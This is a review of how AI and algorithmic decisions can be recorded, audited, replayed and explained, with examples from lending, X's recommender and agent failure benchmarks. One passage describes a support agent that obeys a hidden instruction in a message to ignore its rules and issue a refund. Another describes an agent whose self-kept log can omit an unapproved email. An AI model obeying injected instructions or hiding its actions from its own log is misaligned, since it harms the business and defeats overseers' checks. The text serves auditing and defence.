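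Brandes also separates four properties that are easy to confuse. A record has the right form if it passes mechanical checks, such as having no empty fields. It is adequate if its answers are specific enough for the four uses, which only a reader can judge. For example, "contact the responsible department" fills a field but is too vague to be useful. A record is faithful if it matches what happened, and checking this takes evidence from outside the record. The merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but the decision in it may still be wrong, and the record should then help someone find the mistake.

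### How the questions fared in tests

Brandes wrote three artificial records, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change to a clinical trial's registration. Brandes then made 164 copies of these records, each with one defect, and ran four automatic checks on the copies, including schema validation.

| Seeded defect | Copies | Caught by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| A required property deleted | 51 | 51 |
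| An answer to one of the ten questions emptied | 60 | 0 |
| A field that the particular domain requires deleted | 23 | 0 |
| A contradiction between fields, such as a rule citing unlisted evidence | 30 | 0 |

Brandes had designed the other three checks to catch the remaining defects, so their success was expected. The overall catch rate means little because Brandes chose how many defects of each kind to make. The more informative result is that schema validation accepted a record with no claim, rule, scope or route of challenge. An organisation may therefore report that all its records are valid even when they lack these elements.

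The stricter checks also miss some faults. The schema's five original example records passed all four checks, although they used identical text to explain how to challenge a decision, whether the case was a disputed label or a piece of software. Brandes also rewrote the dataset record to report a split vote as unanimous, and this false record passed every check and read well. Another artificial record applied the clinical-trial rule to a change made too early for the rule to cover. It passed as well, but a reader who followed its instructions would reach a different result and find the mistake.

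Brandes then applied the ten questions to a format that other people had designed, the schema of the public database under the EU's Digital Services Act. This law requires online platforms that restrict a post or an account to give the user a statement of reasons and send a version to the database. The schema's 35 fields fully cover four of the questions: what material the platform used, who decided, under which rule, and with what result. They partly cover what someone asserted and what the result doesn't establish. No field covers why the matter was unsettled, what must stay true, whether someone could re-derive the decision, or how to challenge it. The law does require the statement sent to the user to explain how to challenge the decision.

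Brandes then drew 25 real statements from 25 platforms. All 25 fully stated who decided and what the result was, but 18 had no text explaining why the item broke the rule, even though the schema has a field for this. Only two touched on any of the four questions that the schema omits. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted copying the decision date into the field for the content's date so that the upload would work.

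These figures are a first look at 25 statements, not an estimate for the database, which listed more than 4.7 billion. All but two of the statements came from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, with no independent human coder. The grading rule was also open to interpretation. Under a stricter reading, adopted after the first 13 statements had been read, the number without a real explanation rises from 18 to 24. Brandes reports both figures and notes that the result contradicted the prediction written down beforehand, that most statements would explain the rule in full. Nobody has yet tested whether readers can do the four things better with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one.

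### Where the trail ends in X's code

Outsiders often can't get a record of an individual decision at all, and may have to work from a system's code instead. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, tried this on the roughly 615,000 lines that the social network has published from its recommendation system. They started from the finished timeline and worked backwards, following each signal until they found its source or the trail left the published code. They sorted the components into four tiers:

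- Fully inspectable: the code contains both the logic and the values. For example, it drops every post older than 48 hours before scoring.
- Parameter-dependent: the logic is visible, but X can set the values elsewhere. Posts from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow have their score multiplied by 0.75 by default, but the real figure may differ.
- Interface only: the code calls an outside service or model. The labels that X's language model, Grok, attaches to posts fall into this tier.
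- Opaque: the code contains only a name, as with an internal table of "evergreen" posts.

Bekavac and Mayer traced how X's published code scores one reply, written by a user with a blue checkmark, for a viewer who doesn't follow that user. An outside model predicts the chances of 15 reactions, such as a like or a reply, and the code computes a weighted sum of them. All 30 weights in the published code are set to zero, so the real ones must come from elsewhere. If X uses the default multipliers, the code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56 percent of it.

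In all, they found 13 places where running code depends on something X hasn't published. One concerns the blue checkmark, which users can buy. The 2023 code openly multiplied the scores of these users' posts by four for followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts no longer run, but the checkmark is now an input to the ranking model. Outsiders can see that paying might still affect reach, but not by how much or in which direction.

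Old code can also mislead auditors. The release still contained unused parts of the 2023 system, with 36 references to missing settings. If Bekavac and Mayer had not checked which code could still run, they would have reported these references as gaps in the current system.

The analysis could cover only the code X had released, and it can't show which settings X uses in practice. It also doesn't cover the rewritten version X published in January 2026. More code alone would not make an individual recommendation traceable. Grok labels each post once and X stores the label, but running Grok again on the same post might give a different one. To trace why a post appeared, an investigator would need a decision record containing the stored label and the settings in force at that moment.

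### Intact but incomplete or false

A log that nobody has tampered with can still leave things out. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a firm that says a person approves every email with an attachment that its AI agent sends. The agent's log is signed, its hash chain verifies, and it lists three emails. The mail gateway, a server that all outgoing email passes through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

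An agent's log cannot by itself establish that every email the agent sent was approved. Suppose the agent sends three approved emails and logs them. If it also sent a fourth without approval and left it out, the log would be the same. Anyone who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and "every email was approved" would be wrong in the second. Signing or chaining the log doesn't help, because the fourth email was never in it. One email known to lack approval is enough to disprove the claim.

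The remedy is a second record that the agent can't write to, such as one kept by the gateway. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and others in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain on the log that the agent's software kept about itself revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

Technical failures can leave records incomplete even when no one is dishonest. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) considers software that approves or blocks each action of an AI agent. If the software answers "allow" and then loses the record, the agent acts without leaving evidence. If the record is saved but the answer never arrives, the record shows an action that may not have happened. Such failures are most likely when a system is under strain, which is also when people are likely to want the records. One remedy is to withhold the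 answer until the record is safely stored, though this adds some delay.

People have their own reasons to keep poor records. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems for *Accountability Capture*. Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing them after the audit. *Accountability Capture* mentions falsification among the things that people may do but doesn't count how many respondents had seen it, so Brandes slightly overstates the survey by citing it as evidence that some respondents described falsified records.

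The survey can't show how common any of this is, since the respondents came from an online recruitment platform and described their own workplaces. Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the change positive. In the account of the reversed changes, a log that keeps every version would have exposed both the changes and their reversal. If the employees had entered false figures from the start, the log would have had no changes to record, and only a comparison with another source could have revealed the false figures.

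### Storage, privacy and secrecy

Solozobov estimates that a record with only the compulsory fields takes 200 to 500 bytes and a full one 5 to 20 kilobytes. A lender that makes 400 decisions a day would need less than 3 gigabytes a year for full records, which costs very little. A payment company that makes 1,000 decisions a second would need about 1.7 terabytes a day. Speed may be a bigger problem than storage. Solozobov estimates that a simple hash chain that handles 130 entries a second might manage only 3 to 13 full records a second, but no one has checked this on a working system.

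Keeping full records only for risky decisions saves space, but the company must then recognise the risky ones in advance. The fraudulent payment that scored 0.72 passed as safe, so it could easily have received the lightest record, which omits the score and the threshold.

Privacy conflicts with completeness more seriously. Solozobov recommends storing hashes of personal data instead of the data itself. A hash lets an auditor confirm that a bank statement is the one the lender used, but nobody can recalculate a score from it, so the lender still has to keep the statement somewhere. Hashing also protects short values poorly, because anyone can calculate the hashes of all plausible incomes and look for a match unless the lender mixes in a secret key.

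People may also have a right to have their data deleted, which is hard to reconcile with a log that nobody can change. A common solution is to encrypt the personal data and keep it outside the log. The lender can then destroy the key, which makes the data unreadable and leaves the chain intact, but nobody can re-derive the decision afterward. Employees have privacy interests too, since a log that shows whether they opened a file also shows how fast they work. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* warns against using such logs to justify surveillance and suggests recording who looks at them.

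The same paper proposes protecting trade secrets with a variant of the lineage attestation, in which a supplier publishes a signed reference to its own log and a few harmless details such as the model version. The lender can use this to check identity, but not the quality of the training data.

Another solution is to keep two versions of a record, as the Digital Services Act does with a full statement for the user and a reduced one for the public. Brandes does not specify which of the ten answers the public version should keep. Leaving out how to challenge the decision seems strange, since a complaints address is neither private nor secret.

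## Finding which step of an AI agent's work caused a decision

An investigator who finds that the lender's AI agent read 4,100 euros as 1,400 still has to rerun the decision with the correct figure to learn whether the misreading caused the refusal. This is easy when the agent only supplies the figure and a fixed scoring model estimates the risk. If the estimate falls from 12 percent to 7, the misreading caused the difference, because nothing else changed.

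Suppose instead that the lender gives the whole job to the agent. The agent reads the bank statement, decides whether to ask for a payslip, chooses which checks to run and recommends a loan or a refusal. With the correct income figure, it might have skipped the payslip and run different checks, so every later entry in the log could have been different. The log lists only the steps that followed from the incorrect figure of 1,400. A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so the agent might recommend a refusal on one run and a loan on the next, even with the same figure.

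*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, pays it and sends the customer a polite message. The payment is the most noticeable entry in the log, but it only carries out the decision made in the previous step.

To find the step that caused a bad outcome, Shah's software changes one step of a past run, lets the agent continue from there, and repeats this many times to see how often the outcome still occurs. This is a form of causal attribution, which means establishing which step or input made the difference to an outcome. The software can force a different action, replace what a tool returned, edit the history the agent sees, or swap the model. Its basic operation is resampling, in which the same model chooses again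 at one step from the same information.

### A chain of four steps

The result of resampling a step depends on how the investigator treats the later steps. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates this with an artificial chain whose causes are clear from the way Mahale built it. Each of its four steps produces a 0 or a 1:

1. An idle step picks 0 or 1 at random and has no influence on anything.
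2. A retrieval fetches a piece of information, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance.
3. Another idle step picks 0 or 1 at random.
4. An executing step copies the retrieval's value nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the executing step:

outcome = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × executing step

In the loan example, a 1 could mean evidence against the applicant, and the outcome could measure how strongly the agent recommends a refusal. The retrieval is the decisive step because it counts twice, once directly and once through the step that copies it. In the run Mahale examines, the four steps gave 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

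A step's effect is the average outcome after resampling it, minus the outcome of the original run. Mahale compares three versions:

- For the effect with fresh randomness, every later step chooses again with new random draws.
- For the effect with the original randomness, the later steps react to the change but reuse their random draws from the original run. The executing step's draw told it to copy, so it copies whatever the retrieval now returns.
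- For the direct effect, every later step must repeat exactly what it did in the original run.

| Step | Fresh randomness | Original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idle | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3. Idle | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Executing | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, resampling the first idle step also resamples the retrieval, which is then 0 or 1 with equal chance. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, so the idle step scores −0.50. Resampling the retrieval itself gives the same average and score. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so no number of repetitions can separate them. The last two steps also tie. By then the retrieval is fixed at 1 and the executing step copies it nine times in ten, so the average outcome is 0.95.

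When later steps reuse their original random draws, resampling the first idle step doesn't change the outcome, because the retrieval returns 1 again. Resampling the retrieval still lowers the average outcome to 0.5, so this version distinguishes the idle step from the decisive one.

Holding the executing step at 1 while resampling the retrieval isolates the retrieval's direct effect. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5, with an average of 0.75, so half of the retrieval's effect is direct and the other half passes through the executing step. The calculation is somewhat artificial because it keeps the executing step at 1 even when the retrieval returns 0, a case in which the step would normally be 1 only one time in ten.

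### When the decisive step scores zero

On about one run in ten, the executing step's random draw makes it reverse the retrieval's value. If an investigator replays such a run with the original randomness, a retrieval of 1 still leads to an execution of 0, and a retrieval of 0 to an execution of 1. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the decisive retrieval scores exactly 0, like the idle steps, even though its direct effect on those runs is 0.25 in size. The retrieval also scores 0 with fresh randomness, because the original outcome was already 0.5.

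Mahale simulated 20,000 runs and found the reversal in 9.7 percent of them. The scores cancel exactly only because the retrieval and the executing step have equal weight, a setting Mahale kept because it is the worst case for the method. Unequal weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the retrieval had a weight of 0.6, it would score −0.50 on a run without the reversal but only −0.10 on a reversed run in which it returned 1, an effect small enough that an investigator could easily dismiss it.

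Steps in real systems may well have opposing effects on a decision. A retrieved document might support approving a loan but also cause a later check to raise a flag. In Mahale's worked example of opposing effects, a step has a total effect of +0.30, made up of a direct effect of −0.10 and an effect of +0.40 through later steps. Expressed as a share of the total, the effect through later steps would be 133 percent, so it would make more sense to report both effects with their signs.

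A step also scores zero if it always makes the same choice. The lender's scoring model returns 12 percent every time it receives the same input, so resampling it changes nothing, however much the decision depends on that figure. Mahale treats such a zero as a missing measurement. To measure the step's effect, the investigator would have to force a different figure and see whether the decision changes.

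### Rules that name different steps

Shah had already noticed that early steps that do nothing appear to matter when a run is repeated with fresh randomness. To correct for this, Shah's point-of-commitment rule selects the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. This is the last point at which choosing again could make a failing run succeed.

Mahale compared Shah's rule with one that selects the step with the largest effect under the original randomness. On 60 runs of the four-step chain, Shah's rule selected the executing step every time, while the other rule selected the retrieval step on 52. Both rules selected the executing step on the remaining eight runs, but the arithmetic of the chain implies that they agreed only because the reversal had cancelled the retrieval step's score.

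Both answers are defensible. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, which a lender needs to know when deciding where an employee should intervene. The other rule finds the step whose own action made the difference, which a lender needs to know when looking for the error to fix. If the lender tells an applicant or a regulator that a certain step caused the refusal, it should also say which rule it used.

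*CausalFlow* (2026) identifies the steps responsible for a failure by testing repairs. A language model proposes corrected versions of a step, and the software reruns everything after that step. The step counts as responsible if any corrected version turns the failure into a success. In the loan refusal, correcting the income figure would pass this test, but correcting the agent's final recommendation might too, so several steps can count as responsible for one failure.

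Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses the applicant only if the agent misreads the statement and the employee fails to check it. Fixing either step would prevent the refusal, so each seems fully responsible, and their shares add up to 200 percent. Shah divides the responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. In an artificial test with two such steps and an irrelevant one, the method gave scores of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. The number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of steps, so the software has to estimate the scores from a sample of combinations.

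### Why replay is difficult

All these methods depend on replay, which means running a past decision again from its record, either unchanged or with one step altered. A language model may produce different text even when nothing has changed. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely next word. In a 2025 test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which Mahale describes, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and then began to differ.

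The lab's article, quoted by Willison (2025), says the main cause is the varying load on the server. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and batch size can slightly change the results of the model's calculations. When the lab changed the serving software so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. A lender that rents its model from a supplier can't make that change itself. Even with the change, a different processor or a new software version can alter the text, so a replay is valid only on the original set-up.

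An incomplete snapshot can also make a replay inaccurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools fail at random. They restored each state five times and compared the results with the original run. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Restoring that position as well made every copy match the original.

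An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact. The mistake might have been harmless here, since the final result of the task was the same in every case and no language model took part in the test. Still, it is a good reason to check an unaltered replay against the original run before changing anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed several methods for replaying agents, including Shah's, and found no report of how often the replays matched for any of them.

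Agents also act on the world, so a replay must not send the applicant a second letter. Shah's demonstrations avoid this problem by using simulated tools. Changes that the agent made earlier are harder to handle. If the investigator corrects the income figure in the agent's history but leaves 1,400 in the lender's database, a later step may read the wrong figure again. The replay then shows the effect of the figure in the agent's history, but not the full effect of the misreading.

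The lender could find out whether the misreading made a refusal more likely without an exact replay, by running the agent a few hundred times with each figure and comparing how often it recommends a refusal. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept this approach if someone has shown that a restored agent behaves like an uninterrupted one, within a margin fixed beforehand. It may be the only approach available to a lender that rents its model. The applicant would learn, for example, that the error raised her chance of refusal from 20 to 90 percent, which is useful but doesn't fully establish what caused the decision in her case.

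### Four levels of record

Mahale lists twelve requirements that a record must meet before anyone can calculate these effects, and groups them into four cumulative levels.

| Level | What the record allows | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitoring the system as a whole | General documentation, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses |
| L1 | Reconstructing the steps behind one decision | The order, type, inputs and outputs of the steps; a fixed rule for reading off the outcome |
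| L2 | Replaying the decision with one step changed | The randomness, the model's word probabilities, the serving set-up, the tools that are safe to rerun, and the outside data they read |
| L3 | An attribution that can withstand a challenge | Long enough storage, a complete trail across companies, and effects reported with their signs and with any cases where a calculation was impossible |

In Mahale's reading, the EU's AI Act requires only L0, while most monitoring software already provides L1. The largest gap is between L1 and L2, because calculating either the direct effect or the effect with the original randomness requires an L2 record.

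The most important requirement to adopt early is that the system save a key for every random choice, from which anyone can recompute the draw. The key should depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number. If the draws instead come from one running sequence, a replay that takes an extra step early on will shift all the later draws. The investigator will then unknowingly measure the effect with fresh randomness, and an idle step may again look as important as the decisive one. Developers can build in these keys from the start with no extra effort, but they cannot add them to a past run.

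The most expensive requirement is saving the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words. After the investigator changes a step, the replayed agent reads different text, so its probabilities change and the same random draw may select a different word. With both sets of probabilities, software can make the two runs choose the same word as often as is mathematically possible. If 18 percent of the probability has moved to other words, the runs can match 82 percent of the time. In Mahale's simulations, reusing the draw without this adjustment produced matches up to 63 percent of the time with a vocabulary of 32 words, but as little as 0.4 percent of the time with a vocabulary of 100,000. The simulations used artificial probabilities, not those of a language model. A lender that doesn't save the probabilities can still attribute decisions, but with wider margins of error.

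Most of the other requirements take fewer resources to meet. Recording the serving set-up and labelling each tool as safe or unsafe to rerun takes little storage. Saving every input and output, along with the outside data that tools read, takes more storage as the number of decisions grows. Keeping one complete trail across several companies depends on policy, and the company that built the agent can't do it alone.

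No one has tried the specification on a live system, and Mahale reasoned about its costs but did not measure them. Mahale also planned to test whether ordinary monitoring data can identify the steps that affect a decision, but had no live regulated system to use. We therefore don't know how accurate an attribution from an L2 record would be. The lender may not need an L2 record for every product. If the agent only reads the income figure and a fixed model does the rest, an L1 record and the saved model file are enough to test whether misreading the figure affected the decision.

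### How well language models find the failing step

Because replay takes a lot of time and computation, developers often ask a language model to read the log of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure, which researchers call automated failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the best-known test of this method. It contains logs from teams of AI agents that failed at a task. Annotators marked the earliest step whose error led to the failure, and the agent that took it. The logs average 9 steps in one part of the test and 29 in the other.

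*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues' best accuracy in identifying the right step was 25.5 percent on the short logs and 8.8 percent on the long ones. Identifying the right agent is easier because a team has only a few agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, named the right agent in 60 percent of the long logs but the right step in only 7 percent.

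Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including several from OpenAI and Anthropic, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

| Best result in Zheng and colleagues' test | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Right step | 52 percent (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39 percent (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Right agent | 67 percent (Claude Opus 5) | 82 percent (Claude Opus 5) |

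The scores on the long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test used only 28 long logs. If so, one log changes a score by about 3.6 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Even the best models named the wrong step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

High accuracy on such a test can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that mostly failed by giving up. In three of their test sets, a rule that always named the last step was right 67 to 96 percent of the time without reading the log. When an agent gives up, often no earlier step made success impossible, so by convention the label goes to the step where it stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On the Who&When logs, the best rule based only on position scores 16 percent on the short logs and 12 percent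 on the long ones, so position alone does not explain the 2026 results. But the original 8.8 percent on the long logs was worse than always naming the last step.

The labels may not identify causes. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting a programming agent from many points in 47 failed runs. They let it continue several times from each point, with only the steps it had left, and counted how often it succeeded. If the chance of success falls sharply at a step, that step caused the failure. In one run, the agent went from succeeding in 9 of 32 attempts to 0 of 32 when it ran a harmless-looking file search and turned to the wrong part of the program.

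Shen and colleagues also asked four OpenAI models to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. The researchers tested 95 of the named steps directly and found that the chance had not fallen at 64 of them. The models tended to pick the step where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full or acted on it, rather than the earlier step where it adopted the diagnosis. The two newest models also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator did not clearly do better, since the chance had not fallen at 5 of the annotator's 10 steps that the researchers could check.

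Exact matches were rare partly because, in 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps and no single step accounted for half of the loss. In simulations, even Shen and colleagues' own procedure found the exact step only 28 percent of the time. But their comparison of restarts doesn't depend on an exact match. They calculated that restarting the agent at a point chosen using the measured chances of success would raise its success rate from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting it at the step a model had named would lower the rate by 3 to 8 points. They found the same pattern with a second, weaker agent from the same family, though they tested only programming tasks.

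Measuring the chances took about 331 continuations per run, and the researchers could rebuild only 74 percent of the runs they selected. A lender could hardly do this for every refusal, but it might do it for a few disputed ones. Asking a language model to suggest a likely step first would save little work. In simulations that started the search from a model's suggestion, the suggestion led directly to a confirmed drop in only 40 of 940 attempts.

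*Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, avoids uncertain labels by creating the failures. Its developers replayed the first part of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure. They collected 12,326 failed runs, and the cause of each failure is much more certain than in Who&When. But each run contains one inserted error, so a model could do well on this benchmark and still be poor at explaining failures that build up over many steps, which were the majority in Shen and colleagues' runs.

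## What it means for a decision to be understandable, and to whom

An investigator who finds that a misread income figure raised an applicant's chance of refusal from 20 to 90 percent knows what went wrong, but the applicant can't tell from those numbers whether to complain.

Understandability is the degree to which a given stakeholder can grasp a decision well enough to do what they need to do about it. A stakeholder is anyone who needs to understand the decision, including the applicant, the employee, the developer and the auditor. Because understandability is relative, a claim that a decision is understandable is incomplete unless it specifies to whom, in which aspect, in what context and for what purpose.

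### Definitions from requirements engineering

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019), a requirements engineering paper, defines explanation relative to a target group. Information explains something to the group if taking it in makes any representative member understand that thing. In the paper's example, a navigation system sends a driver off a freeway and back on at the next opportunity because of an accident on the section in between. An engineer could find this reason in the system's log of traffic messages. An average driver couldn't, but a symbol on the map might be enough to explain the detour.

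*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) reports that Köhl and others then added the aspect and the context to the definition. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) arrived at a similar definition in *Exploring Explainability* after reviewing 229 papers and holding a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. They call an aspect of a system explainable to an addressee in a given context if someone or something can give the addressee information that enables them to understand it. The explainer can be a person, so a lender's system might still count as explainable, even if its model is obscure, when complaints staff can work out what happened and tell the applicant.

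The aspect might be the criteria behind one refusal, the model's internal workings or its accuracy across all applicants. The context includes time pressure and what is at stake. A two-page account of a score may be clear to an employee with ten minutes to spare but useless to one with 400 files to get through that day. Leue and colleagues also include the goal of the explanation. An applicant deciding whether to complain needs the income figure the lender used, while one deciding when to reapply needs to know what figure would be enough.

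These definitions differ on how much an explanation must achieve. Köhl's version requires it to make people understand. Leue and colleagues require only that it contribute to understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges. That is a fair description of conversation, but the requirement is weak. Almost any true sentence about the model contributes something, so a lender could hardly fail to meet it, though it could fail to meet Köhl's.

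Bohlender and Köhl refer to a representative member so that one driver who can't read maps wouldn't disqualify a good map, but this would also let a lender write for its typical applicant and ignore people who read poorly or are still learning the language. A requirement can prevent this by naming such groups separately and setting the share of each that must understand.

Many researchers and developers don't specify what makes a decision understandable, or to whom. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) found that only 56 of 105 studies defined explainability, even implicitly. In interviews for *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), developers pointed to vague wording and missing test criteria in real explainability requirements.

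### Who the stakeholders are

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) considers the question in terms of people's desiderata, meaning their interests, expectations and needs regarding a system. It identifies five classes of stakeholder, which *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. At the lender, the employee who works with the score is the user, the applicant is an affected party, and the manager who brought in the system is the deployer.

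The word "user" is easy to misread here, because many people would take it to mean the applicant. A lender could test its explanations on "users" who are its own staff, get excellent results, and still not know whether applicants understand them.

Langer and colleagues propose a model in which explanations give people information, the information helps them understand, and their understanding helps to satisfy a desideratum such as fairness. They distinguish between knowing whether a system is fair and making it fair. If the applicant fully understands her refusal and concludes that the lender was unfair, the explanation has worked, but someone still has to change the system to make it fair.

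Some people do not want to understand a decision. Smith (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, gave respondents a list of possible disclosures, from training data to ways of requesting a review, that also included the option "I prefer just the answer." Someone who chooses that option for a film recommendation may well choose a different one for a loan decision.

### A state of mind or a set of abilities

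One common view is that understanding a loan refusal is a state of mind, roughly an accurate inner picture of how the causes fit together. Another is that it is a set of abilities, such as predicting what the lender will do next time. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) includes both by distinguishing comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do or decide something.

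How to test understanding depends on whether it is defined as a state of mind or a set of abilities. If it is a state of mind, a task gives only indirect evidence of it. An applicant who fails a task may still understand the decision, and one who passes may have guessed, so the tester has to collect several kinds of evidence and infer whether the applicant understands. If it is a set of abilities, the tester decides beforehand what the applicant must be able to do and checks whether they can do it reliably.

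In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) defend the ability view. They draw on philosophy, psychology and computer science to identify six clusters of abilities, shown here with examples and possible tests from the lender.

| Ability | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | The employee knows that "12 percent" is an estimated risk of non-payment | Ask what the figure stands for |
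| Assessing | The applicant notices that 1,400 euros isn't her income | Mix sound and faulty refusals and ask which are faulty |
| Predicting | A loan broker foresees whom the lender will refuse | Ask for the outcome of new cases |
| Intervening | The applicant works out what would turn the refusal into a loan | Make the change and rerun the decision |
| Explaining | A complaints officer accounts for the refusal | Ask for it in the officer's own words, then ask follow-up questions |
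| Designing | A developer specifies a scoring model part by part | Check whether it meets set limits on accuracy and fairness |

Speith and colleagues arrange these abilities as a pyramid with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top, but the order isn't strict. Someone can explain how a model reached an output without being able to assess whether the output was appropriate, because assessing it takes knowledge of lending. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing it in their sense, since the developer never specifies how its parts produce the result.

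Contesting a decision depends on more than one ability. In the paper's example, a rejected job applicant first has to assess whether the rejection was appropriate. If it isn't obvious why the criteria are good, the hiring manager also has to be able to explain why. The loan applicant would need the income figure and some justification of the lender's 10 percent threshold.

The philosopher Krishnan objects that such abilities result from interpretability but don't define it. Similarly, a person could understand a decision and still lack the ability. For example, an applicant who writes German badly may understand the refusal but fail a written test in German. Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not capture the whole concept, but argue that people often need them anyway. This seems right for the complaints officer, who has to explain the refusal. It is less convincing for the applicant,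 and a fair test would let her answer in her own language.

Conversely, people can pass a test of understanding without understanding the decision. They can repeat an explanation by rote, or guess. If a lender refuses 80 percent of applicants, anyone who always answers "refused" will be right 80 percent of the time. Bohlender and Köhl give the example of an engineer who can install a ready-made fix for a bug without understanding the bug. Testers can avoid most of these problems by asking people to restate the explanation in their own words, using altered cases with equal numbers of approvals and refusals, or giving the engineer a related bug without the fix.

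Asking people whether they understand is a poor test on either view. Speith and colleagues rule out self-reports because such reports can't separate the feeling of understanding from the ability itself. They cite a 2002 experiment by Rozenblit and Keil in which people consistently overrated their understanding of everyday objects.

Krishnan would rather drop the concept and work directly on goals such as fairness. Speith and colleagues reply that many goals share a need for knowledge, and that someone has to be able to tell whether a system has met them. For example, an auditor has to be able to assess whether lending is fair before certifying that it is.

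The ability view is useful for setting a requirement because an organisation can fail the test. Its weakness is that the requirement may test the wrong ability. If a lender only has to show that applicants recognise the outcome, a letter with "refused" in large type will pass. Speith and colleagues don't aim to bring everyone to the top of the pyramid. The requirement should test the ability that the person needs for their purpose.

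### Neighbouring terms

Researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably, as Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 articles. The differences between these terms matter when someone has to write a test.

Interpretability usually describes a model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton showed that the word covers several properties, some of which concern how far people can see the way a model works:

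- A model is simulatable if a person could work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense by itself.
- It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training procedure behaves, for example that it always settles on one solution.

Lipton contrasted these with post-hoc interpretability, which means extracting useful information from a trained model, such as a description in words or a set of similar cases. This information may not show how the model works. Later research mostly uses "simulatability" to mean how well a person can predict a system's outputs, which is easier to test.

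A model can be interpretable even if its decisions are hard for some people to understand. A statistician could calculate a score from five weights by hand, but the applicant being scored may not know what a weight is. *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* puts interpretable and understandable systems in separate classes.

Chazette and colleagues define explainability by whether someone can supply a suitable explanation. Explainability is a means to understandability, but it doesn't always improve it. They found that explainability may affect 57 qualities, and they record both benefit and harm to understandability, noting that explanations can overwhelm people with information. Legibility is whether people can make out what is in front of them, which corresponds roughly to recognising, so a well-printed letter may be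 legible without giving any reasons.

Satisfaction, trust and persuasion concern how people feel about a decision or respond to it. The applicant may be satisfied with a courteous letter that explains nothing. If she learns that a former employee picked the threshold and gave no reason, she will understand the refusal better and probably trust the lender less. Speith and colleagues think explanations should raise trust only by helping people assess whether a system deserves it.

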